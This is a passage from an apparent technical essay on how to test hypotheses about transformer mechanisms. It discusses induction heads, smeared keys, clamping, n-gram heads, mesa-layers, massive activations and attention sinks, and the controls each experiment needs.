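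Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter took a simpler approach in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023). They noticed that in pretrained vision transformers, the product of the query and key matrices often looked like a multiple of the identity matrix, and the product of the value and output matrices like a negative multiple of it. They initialized new models with approximately these patterns, without copying any trained weights. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, and by more than 4 on the larger ImageNet.

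The researchers designed these initial weights to resemble pretrained ones, so the resemblance isn't evidence of anything. The gain in accuracy can be evidence that the pattern gives training a better place to start. The pattern may help because it lets each position begin by attending to similar positions, or only because gradients behave better there. A gain in speed or accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

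### Why survival isn't preference

A supplied mechanism can survive training even if training from random weights would rarely produce it, because gradient descent depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights. Suppose two mechanisms, A and B, both solve a task with zero error, and 99 out of 100 random initializations lead to B. A network that starts at A has no error to reduce, so the gradient is zero and training leaves it at A every time. Someone who saw only that experiment would wrongly conclude that training favours A.

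A mechanism can persist in this way without being the best available, as long as it is a local optimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. Reaching a better mechanism might require dismantling part of the current one first, which would temporarily increase the loss, and gradient descent follows only the local slope. The starting point can matter this much even when nobody supplies a finished mechanism. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* shows this in a three-layer experiment where the initialization determined which of three induction circuits the model learned.

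The same caution applies to proofs. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that when a transformer can write out intermediate steps, training converges to nearly the hand-written construction. The proof assumes an initialization that zeroes the blocks of weights the construction doesn't need and keeps the essential ones, so training only has to adjust the magnitudes of the remaining blocks. Because the result is about learning, it is stronger than an existence proof, but it doesn't cover training from an ordinary random start.

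In a more demanding experiment, the researcher would damage the mechanism before training, by adding noise to the supplied weights or shrinking them to a tenth of their size, and see whether training repairs it. Recovery from heavy damage would mean that a wide range of starting points leads to the mechanism, which makes it more likely that random ones do too. The researcher could also start other networks from a rival mechanism, B, that is as accurate as the original, A. If training repaired A and converted B into A, that would be much better evidence of a preference for A than A's survival alone. If training left both unchanged, A's survival would not be evidence about which one an unconstrained model uses.

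## Making a mechanism easier to form

A mechanism that researchers build into a model can survive training even if training would never have produced it. Researchers can avoid this problem by only making the mechanism easier to form and leaving the rest to training. They then check whether the model gains an ability it lacked, or gains it sooner. The mechanism may still not form, so the result isn't guaranteed. But the same change may also help a different mechanism that produces the same ability.

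### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues found that language models with more than one layer gain most of their in-context learning in a short period early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The drop is under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before this period and about 0.4 nats for the rest of training. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads form in the same period. One-layer models never form them, and their in-context learning never improves much.

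The two changes could coincide for another reason. As Olsson and colleagues point out, this may be when a model first learns to combine the work of different layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once, induction heads among them. They therefore changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needs two layers. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

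kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own trainable number α, and the function σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1.

In the sequence A B C D A, suppose training pushes σ(α) close to 0 for some head. The key at B is then almost exactly A's key. The query from the final A matches it, so the head attends to B and copies it forward without a previous-token head. If σ(α) is a half, the match is less selective, because A's key also makes up part of the key at the final A. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works like an ordinary attention head.

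Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched what we would expect if the mechanism were a main source of in-context learning. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than their ordinary counterparts. The one-layer result also weakens the alternative explanation that in-context learning improves because models become able to combine layers. A one-layer model has no other layer to combine with, so a large gain on this measure can't require that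 ability.

Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the change made less difference. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, but noted that larger models may have other mechanisms and that the experiment doesn't rule out a change of mechanism later in training.

### What else smeared keys could help

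The experiment could have failed, since training might have left σ(α) near 1 in every head, or the one-layer models might have learned induction and gained little from it. The result is therefore evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the same gain would be if ordinary models did in-context learning some other way.

Smeared keys help any computation that depends on the previous token. With a key that describes two tokens, a head can distinguish "York" in "New York" from "York" alone. A model that recognizes more of the names and phrases in a text has more information about its subject, which should lower the loss on later tokens. This measure would count that as in-context learning even if the model never copied what followed an earlier token.

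*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more specific rival explanation, in which the purpose of the previous-token step is to build a small training set of inputs and outputs, and later layers fit a model to it. Suppose each token is a vector and the next vector is roughly a linear function of the current one. A model could estimate that function from the sequence so far and apply it to the latest vector. To do so, it needs to pair each vector with its successor. A smeared key makes that easy, because the key can describe the preceding token while the value describes the token itself.

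An induction head finds the earlier vector most similar to the current one and copies the vector that followed it, whereas the rival mechanism fits one function to all the pairs of consecutive vectors. Smeared keys make both mechanisms easier to form.

Control architectures could rule out some of these explanations. Each of the following would add one trainable number per head, as the original does, and give a one-layer model information about neighbouring tokens, but only the original lets a single head do induction.

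| Change to a one-layer model | What a head could do at the end of A B C D A |
|---|---|
| Mix each key with the previous key (the original) | Find B, because A came before it, and copy B |
| Mix each key with the key two positions back | Find C, because A came two places before it, and copy C |
| Mix each value with the previous value | Find the first A and copy whatever came before it |
| Mix each query with the previous query | Find earlier copies of A or D, but not what followed A |

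If the control models gained about as much in-context learning as the original, the gain could be explained without induction. If only the original gained, a general benefit from knowing the neighbouring tokens would be an unlikely explanation.

These controls would not rule out the fitted-function rival, since it too needs the preceding token in the key. Distinguishing it from induction requires a task on which the two rules make different errors. Von Oswald and colleagues compared them on sequences that followed a linear rule, lengthening the vectors and the sequences in proportion. As the vectors grew, copying from similar vectors became less accurate, while fitting a linear function was hardly affected. In their trained transformers, they could replace any one attention layer after the first with linear attention with little loss in performance, provided the vectors were long enough.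 This is evidence that those transformers fit a function. But text consists of discrete tokens that often repeat exactly, so copying is a much more natural strategy for text than for their task.

The earlier gains in deeper models are harder to interpret, because many changes can speed up training. A better understanding of why induction heads appear when they do would help.

### Clamping activations during training

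In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied parts of the mechanism one at a time. Their method, called clamping, holds chosen activations throughout training at the values they would have if one part of the circuit already worked, while the rest of the network learns as usual.

The researchers used two-layer, attention-only transformers and a small artificial task. Each input shows two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeats one of the characters, and the network must give that character's label. The researchers assigned labels at random for every input so that the network couldn't memorize the pairings. At first the network learned only to choose one of the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

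To find out what caused the plateau, Singh and colleagues kept one induction head in the second layer and clamped different parts of the circuit.

| Part supplied | Part left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 steps |
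| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | A much smoother fall |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | A smooth fall with no plateau |

"What needs to go right for an induction head?" concludes that three subcircuits have to develop together. One finds the previous token and copies it forward, another matches the query to the right key, and the last copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as the easy part.

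A simple model explains why three parts produce a plateau when none of them does so alone. Suppose the network's output is the product abc, the target is 1, and gradient descent minimizes ½(1 − abc)². The rate at which a grows is then

da/dt = (1 − abc) bc

If all three numbers start at 0.01, a grows at a rate of about 0.0001. With c clamped at 1, the rate is about 0.01. With both b and c clamped at 1, it is about 0.99, almost 10,000 times the original rate. Each part learns slowly while the others work poorly, because improving it hardly changes the output.

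Smeared keys supply roughly the first of the three subcircuits, but matching and copying still have to develop together. This would explain why smeared keys make induction heads form earlier in deeper models without removing the sudden improvement. Clamping the first layer to a perfect attention pattern didn't shorten the plateau, which is evidence that learning where to attend in that layer isn't the main obstacle.

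*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports a compatible result in an even simpler model, whose training reduces to changes in 19 numbers. Three of those numbers make up the induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so its formation didn't require the other 16 to change.

Both experiments used tasks that an induction circuit can solve and memorized associations cannot. They are good evidence about how induction heads form, but they can't show how much a language model relies on those heads. Singh and colleagues found that adding more possible labels made copying slower to learn without affecting matching, so they predict that a larger vocabulary may delay the formation of induction heads. Researchers could test this prediction on language models without clamping anything.

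The researchers also trained the network with all but one of its second-layer heads switched off throughout. Whichever head they left on, the network reached the same near-perfect accuracy as the full one, but took longer. The extra heads therefore made training faster even though the finished network didn't need them, so evidence that a component speeds up learning doesn't show that the trained model depends on it.

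### Which kind of in-context learning?

Yin and Steinhardt call the measure used in the smeared-key experiment the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy.

The measures can give different results because they test different abilities. A model that learns to repeat the names in a long story will have a larger token-loss difference. But in the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the right answer is "Lima". Neither "Peru" nor "Lima" appears earlier, so an induction head that relies on exact matches has nothing to copy. The model has to work out from the examples that the task is to name capitals, and then recall the capital of Peru.

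Function-vector heads seem to carry that information about the task. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from earlier work by Eric Todd and colleagues. They first recorded each head's average output, ā, over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "France" might come with "Tokyo", which left the model with little information about the task. Finally, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how far the probability of the correct answer rose:

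score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A high score means that the head's average output is enough to restore some of what the shuffled examples no longer provide. Inserting the sum of the best-scoring heads' outputs into the model recovered most of the lost accuracy in nearly all of the 12 models.

The ablations described in the first section showed that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in large models. But these heads are easy to confuse with induction heads. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the others the overlap was only 5–15%. Even so, in most models the top function-vector heads also ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated one kind of head, they therefore excluded any that were also top heads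 of the other kind.

The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually until the end of training, whereas the token-loss difference in Olsson and colleagues' models levelled off early. These were different models, but the contrast suggests that much of few-shot ability develops after the sudden improvement ends.

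This narrows the 2022 conclusion considerably. Olsson and colleagues chose the token-loss difference because it is more general, and noted that overall loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks. That correlation isn't enough to show that the same mechanism is behind both measures. The smeared-key experiment supports the claim that induction heads help models use a long text to predict its later tokens, but it provides little support for the claim that they are how large models learn from examples in a prompt, which is what many readers understand by "in-context learning".

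Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning by helping function-vector heads form, though this doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never did induction. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism, but their ablations are evidence against that.

They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Smeared keys could be used to make induction heads form earlier instead. If induction is a stepping stone to function-vector heads, those heads should then also form earlier, and few-shot accuracy should rise earlier. If function-vector heads appeared at the usual time, that would count against the conjecture. An earlier appearance would be weaker evidence in its favour, because smeared keys might help both kinds of head directly.

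### Heads that match longer phrases

A stronger way to help a mechanism form is to hard-wire the useful operation into a new component and let the model learn how to use its output. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with n-gram heads, which generalize the induction head. A 2-gram head matches the last two tokens instead of only the current one, so at the end of A B C … A B it attends to C.

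The idea came from studying an artificial task. Each input contained 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated language with its own rules about which symbol may follow which, and the model had to predict each next symbol. Ordinary transformers learned this much better than the nine other architectures tested. In a trained transformer with eight layers and one attention head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the preceding token, and the head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. A large transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a model that counts three-symbol sequences than to the true probabilities.

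Attention patterns and similar predictions don't prove that a transformer relies on such heads, but other work makes it plausible that training produces them. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), ordinary attention-only transformers learned to predict sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two. They improved suddenly between long plateaus, relying first on how common each symbol was, then on pairs, and finally on triples. By the end, their predictions were the best possible.

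Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads whose attention nobody trains. At position i, the head gives equal weight to every earlier position j for which

(xⱼ₋ₙ, …, xⱼ₋₁) = (xᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, …, xᵢ)

The n tokens just before position j are the same as the last n tokens. Training sets only two matrices, which determine how the model combines information from those positions with what it already has. With n = 1, this is a hard-wired induction head.

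They added heads for n = 1, 2 and 3 to several kinds of model. Two of these, RetNet and GLA, are recurrent designs that compress the past into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every token. The artificial-language scores in the table are distances from the true probabilities, where 0 is perfect. For ordinary text, the models had 340 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, and the scores are perplexities. (A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens.)

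| Model | Artificial languages, alone | With n-gram heads | Ordinary text, alone | With n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.217 | 16.55 | 15.86 (4.2% lower) |
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.207 | 15.65 | 15.24 (2.6% lower) |
| Transformer | 0.203 | not reported | 16.96 | 15.82 (6.7% lower) |

In the models of ordinary text, the new layers had the same number of parameters as the layers they replaced, so the gains didn't come from size. In a further control, the added heads in GLA matched only single tokens, and perplexity fell by just 0.7%. Most of GLA's gain therefore came from the longer matches rather than from simply adding a new kind of layer.

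On artificial languages, the transformer seems to have learned n-gram heads without help, while the recurrent models needed hard-wired ones to catch up. On ordinary text, the transformer gained more from hard-wired heads than either recurrent model did. Akyürek and colleagues infer that current models are not good at learning this mechanism from text, at least at this size. If they are right, the gain is evidence that ordinary models lack good n-gram heads, which counts against the claim that these models use them.

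Part of the gain may also come from the mechanism forming earlier. In Olsson and colleagues' models, ordinary induction heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and training for both versions here stopped at 7 billion. Heads that match longer phrases may take longer to form. Training both versions for much longer would show whether the gap closes.

### A layer that solves the learning problem

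Von Oswald and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same kind of experiment. They extended the earlier work on in-context gradient descent to transformers trained to predict the next vector in a sequence. They hypothesized that such a transformer fits a small linear model to the sequence so far and improves the fit from layer to layer. They called this mesa-optimization, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues coined for optimization that a network acquires through training.

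If ordinary layers approach the best fit gradually, a layer that computes it directly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer. At each position it finds the matrix Φ that best maps the keys seen so far to their values, by minimizing

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

The second term discourages large entries in Φ, and training sets λ for each head. The layer then applies Φ to the current query q. With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, its answer is

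VKᵀ (KKᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ q

Linear attention computes only VKᵀq. The inverse in the mesa-layer corrects for how large the keys are and how much they overlap. For example, if keys 1 and 2 have values 2 and 4, and the query is 3, linear attention gives (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 30. The mesa-layer divides this by 1² + 2² + 1/λ. When λ is large, the result is almost exactly 6, which is correct because each value is twice its key.

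Von Oswald and colleagues tested the mesa-layer on sequences in which each vector was a rotation or reflection of the one before, plus noise, with the rotation or reflection chosen at random for each sequence. A single mesa-layer did much better than a single linear attention layer, and six linear attention layers nearly matched it. A two-layer network combining one ordinary attention layer with one mesa-layer predicted these sequences, and two harder kinds, better than ordinary transformers with seven attention layers.

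"Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers" presents the mesa-layer as an additional way to verify its hypothesis, because the hypothesis implies that the layer should help. But on the basic task, the layer should help whatever an ordinary transformer does, because it fits a linear model by least squares, which is close to the best possible method for sequences that follow a linear rule. The gain is nearly as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true, so it is very weak evidence about ordinary transformers.

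Their tests on unmodified transformers are more convincing. The predictions of transformers with three and seven attention layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as those of a hand-designed fitting algorithm did when run for three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers. Linear probes could also read the next vector more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, as expected if the fit improves with depth.

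The most informative result came from sequences that all followed the same matrix. The transformers could store this matrix in their weights instead of estimating it from the context. They predicted far better than the fitting algorithms, and the researchers found no good evidence of mesa-optimization in their weights or activations. Networks with a mesa-layer also beat the fitting algorithms, so they too had learned the matrix during training, even though the layer was designed to estimate it from each sequence. Whether a model uses a mechanism can therefore depend on the data, even when the mechanism is built in.

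*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* supports this for a one-layer linear transformer. The model learns to implement one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution. Otherwise, it generally learns something else. Ordinary text is very different from the data in any of these settings, so whether language models perform mesa-optimization remains an open question.

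### From better performance to use

Akyürek and colleagues took an improvement as a sign that ordinary models are bad at something, while von Oswald and colleagues took one as a sign that ordinary models already do something similar. Either interpretation could be right, because a gain is likely in both cases, just as a calculator improves the answers of both someone who does long multiplication slowly and someone who guesses.

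A performance gain from an added component is evidence against the claim that the ordinary model already carries out the mechanism as well as the component does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the component might take over work the model was already doing well and free its other layers for something else. An added mechanism can easily be useful even if unconstrained models lack it, and the most useful additions may well be ones that rarely form during training.

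Better controls can identify the source of a performance gain without settling this question. *MesaNet* (2025), a later study of the mesa-layer, compared it with other designs by changing only the layer that combines information across positions, and tuned the competing designs extensively. We can therefore be fairly confident that a difference in performance comes from the layer, but the comparison doesn't show what the other models compute.

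A small gain is just as ambiguous. The 0.7% improvement from single-token heads in GLA could mean that GLA already matches single tokens well, or that matching single tokens exactly doesn't help much on ordinary text. Testing the unmodified model on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy would help to decide. A model that already matches single tokens should predict the copy well, and nothing else in the sequence makes the next token predictable.

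## Supplying a function and seeing whether the natural structure disappears

A gain in performance from an added component is hard to interpret, so looking at what the rest of the network stops doing can be more informative. If a structure forms in ordinary models because it performs some function, a model that gets that function from an added component should not need to form it.

Similarly, pea plants grow far fewer root nodules, which house nitrogen-fixing bacteria, in soil rich in nitrate. This is good evidence that the nodules are there to supply nitrogen, especially if a fertilizer without nitrogen doesn't have the same effect.

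This argument from disappearance isn't circular, because the researcher builds in one thing and measures another. Adding the component doesn't guarantee that the natural structure will disappear, since the structure may still form if the model doesn't learn to use the component or if the structure has another purpose.

### Massive activations

The best-known use of this argument concerns a few very large activations in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an openly available Meta model, the residual stream for a short sentence holds about 40,000 numbers at each layer, with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of them are massive, and the largest reaches 2,622. The massive activations are always in the same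 two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and hardly change until layer 30 of 32.

To find out whether the model depends on these numbers, Sun and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear.

| Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% |
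| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of medium-sized activations to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends heavily on the massive activations, but they carry no information about the particular text, since replacing them with their average over other texts works just as well. In this respect they resemble a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

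### What a constant could be for

The weights in an attention head sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Many heads put the excess weight on a token with little meaning, usually the first, which is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

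Massive activations can make a token easy to use as a sink. Before each attention layer, the model divides the vector at each position by its root mean square. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector, the size used in LLaMA2-7B, is 2,000 and the rest are 0.2. The root mean square is about 31, so the large coordinate becomes 64 and the others become 0.006. In an ordinary vector whose coordinates are all about 0.2, each would become about 1. Normalization therefore erases nearly everything about the token except its massive activation, leaving almost the same vector for every text. A head can learn to turn that vector into a key that most queries match.

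### Supplying the constant directly

Sun and colleagues reasoned that a model given constant keys and values wouldn't need to manufacture them. They added two learned vectors to each head, a key k′ and a value v′, which are the same for every input:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the width of the head. The calculation runs as if the text had one more token, which exists only inside the attention layer.

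They then trained three versions of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on about 2 billion tokens each. One was standard, one had a learnable sink token at the start of every text, and one had the extra keys and values. All three did equally well on held-out text, but only the version with the extra keys and values lost its massive activations. Most of its attention went to k′, even in the first layer.

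The version with a sink token gave the heads somewhere to put their attention, but the network still had to give that token a suitable key in each layer, and it apparently kept using massive activations to do so.

### A constant or a volume control?

The disappearance doesn't settle which function the extra vectors took over, because they do two things at once. If a head puts a share p of its attention on k′, its output is

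(1 − p) × (ordinary attention output) + p v′

The first term scales down the head's ordinary output by an amount that depends on the current query, and the second adds a constant. With p = 0.9, for example, only a tenth of the ordinary output remains.

Sun and colleagues also tried three other additions to GPT-2, and massive activations formed with all of them. One of these added a learned v′ to each head's output. If massive activations served only to add a constant, this addition should have prevented them.

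An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, compared five kinds of attention to test whether the outliers serve to add a constant or to scale the head's output. Neither a fixed constant nor one whose strength varied with the context prevented the outliers. The extra keys and values prevented them, and so did a factor that only scaled the head's output according to the context. Since that factor adds no constant, the outliers' function is more likely to be scaling. Massive activations were originally described as biases, which fits their nearly constant values but is probably misleading about their purpose.

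One of the failed additions complicates this account. It set k′ and v′ to zero, which still lets a head reduce its output, but only by pushing all its ordinary scores well below zero. Perhaps that is hard to learn in training. If so, a natural structure can persist because the substitute is hard to use, even when the hypothesis about its function is correct.

### Register tokens

Massive activations also occur in some vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed giving these models extra learnable tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The registers made attention maps smoother and improved performance. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the registers collect information about the whole image.

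In the largest of these models, Sun and colleagues found massive activations in one register and in none of the patches, which suggests that the register had taken over a role that patches used to play. To test what the registers contained, they replaced every register's contents, at every layer, with an average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes.

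This is strong evidence against the idea that registers help classification by collecting information about each image, because the replacement removed all such information. Registers might still collect information that matters for other tasks, such as outlining objects, which the test didn't cover.

### Other models, other results

The two main pieces of evidence about language models came from different models: Sun and colleagues showed that massive activations were indispensable in LLaMA2 and that they could be made to disappear in GPT-2. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments more widely in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, and the results are less consistent with each other than the original paper suggests.

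In one study, setting massive activations to zero raised LLaMA2-7B's perplexity from 5.13 to almost 9,000. But it raised GPT-2's only from 30.42 to 30.57 and did not change OPT-6.7B's. So in GPT-2, either the massive activations do little for prediction or later layers can make up for their loss.

Owen and colleagues also trained models with the extra keys and values. In GPT-2, massive activations shrank as before, but the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512. Heads in layers 3 to 6 of that model attended to the extra key, but later layers attended to the first token again.

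The failure in the LLaMA-style model is evidence against the claim that these vectors can replace massive activations in any transformer. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis about function, because the later layers hardly used the substitute. After a negative result like this, researchers should check whether the model used the added component before concluding that the structure serves another purpose.

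### Gated attention

A gate supplies the scaling function more directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output Y of an attention head by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, σ maps each coordinate to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. When a head's output isn't useful at some position, the gate can scale it to near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a sink.

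Qiu and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens and compared several gates. The activation figure in the table is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
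| On the values | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The best gate nearly eliminated both massive activations and sinks. The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but only about a third of the attention to the first token. This second gate depends on the token that a head attends to, not on the position doing the attending, so a head can't use it to switch off at one position and stay on at the next, and would still need a sink.

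The result also shows that sinks can exist without massive activations of the usual size. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed that each can be reduced with little or no reduction in the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and used a score called the sink ratio to measure how common sinks were. Adding a normalization step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. When they instead trained a model to predict only tokens preceded by a long text, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while the largest activation rose to 38,470.

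An experiment that makes massive activations disappear doesn't necessarily remove attention sinks or reveal what sinks are for. It was natural to treat the two as a single phenomenon because they usually occur together in ordinary models.

### Did the change only alter training?

The main rival explanation is that the added component only changed the optimization. Massive activations and sinks might have no function and be side effects of how training usually goes, in which case a component could prevent them just by making training smoother. Qiu and colleagues found that gates do make training smoother, almost eliminating sudden jumps in the loss and allowing higher learning rates.

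Optimization settings can affect these structures. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and changed nothing else, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 18.6%. Perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 11.8, whereas their gated models lost their sinks without a similar rise in perplexity. Poor training therefore can't explain the gates' effect, but some other change in training might.

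A good control would add a component of similar size in the same place, with a similar effect on training, that can't perform the function. This is the equivalent of fertilizer without nitrogen. Two existing experiments come close:

- The gate in the last row of the table can't fall below 0.5, so it can never shut a head off. It improved perplexity but left sinks and massive activations almost intact.
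- Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared gates that respond to the input with gates whose learned settings are the same for every input. With a separate gate for each head or channel, the responsive gates reduced the sink ratio to between 4.5% and 6.4%, while the fixed gates left it above 41%. Perplexity was nearly the same for both.

These controls make the rival explanation much less likely for sinks. The case is weaker for massive activations. Even the fixed gates cut the largest one from 3,818 to about 1,900, so part of the reduction must have come from something other than input-dependent gating. Neither control was matched for its effect on training stability. A stricter experiment would tune the two versions until their losses and gradients followed similar paths, and then compare the structures.

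Another approach is to prevent the structure from forming and see whether the model still trains. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in models with 2 billion parameters by capping every activation in the residual stream. Training an ordinary model failed completely with a cap of 10 or 100. A model with gates trained successfully even with a cap of 10, and its final loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960. We would expect this if the gates had taken over the structure's function. But the result doesn't fully exclude the rival explanation that the gates simply make training more robust, since that could also help a model train under the cap.

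Researchers could also remove the gates from a trained model and continue training. If models form sinks because they need a way to switch heads off, the sinks should return.

### One function, several circuits

Researchers have to intervene on a model that still has the structure to learn how it worked, because even a well-controlled disappearance doesn't show this. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in ordinary GPT-2 to an interaction between three parts of the model.

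GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with massive activations in three coordinates. In later layers, the key matrix converts this signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, a constant that the head adds to every query. This raises position 1's attention score by a similar amount whichever token is attending.

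Ran-Milo and colleagues compared ten conditions, one of them the unmodified model, on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each sample paid to position 1. These are the most informative conditions:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to position 1 | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
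| Position vector 1 replaced with position vector 2 | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| MLP-processed signals for positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Same swap using the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Word content of the first token removed | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Key-matrix columns for the three massive coordinates zeroed | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Three random key-matrix columns zeroed | 0.563 | 100% |

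The controls make this account persuasive. Removing the first token's word content or three random columns changed almost nothing, so the damage in the other rows didn't come from interfering with the model in general. The account is still incomplete, because 45% of the attention remained without the query biases.

But none of the three parts is necessary. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to architectures that form sinks without a query bias, without MLPs, or without position vectors. Those models can't be using the GPT-2 circuit as described.

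Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe a different route in Llama-style models, which don't add position vectors to their tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention head transforms it the same way whatever text follows. This moves it towards a direction that an early MLP amplifies enormously. In the seven models they tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

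*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several model families massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, through its normalization and MLP weights, and takes this as a sign of a shared mechanism. That may be right for modern models with similar designs, but when Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced the MLPs with extra attention layers, massive activations still formed, building up gradually over several layers. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the timing also varies, with massive activations appearing two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

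The disappearance of sinks doesn't show whether GPT-2 and Llama switch heads off with the same circuit or different ones, because a gate should make those circuits unnecessary either way. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore close to 1. The gating experiments are good evidence that sinks have a particular function, which is to let a head reduce its output when it has nothing useful to add. Showing that different models share one circuit would require interventions like those of Ran-Milo and colleagues in each model, with matching parts producing matching effects.

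## Restricting a model to the form the hypothesis predicts

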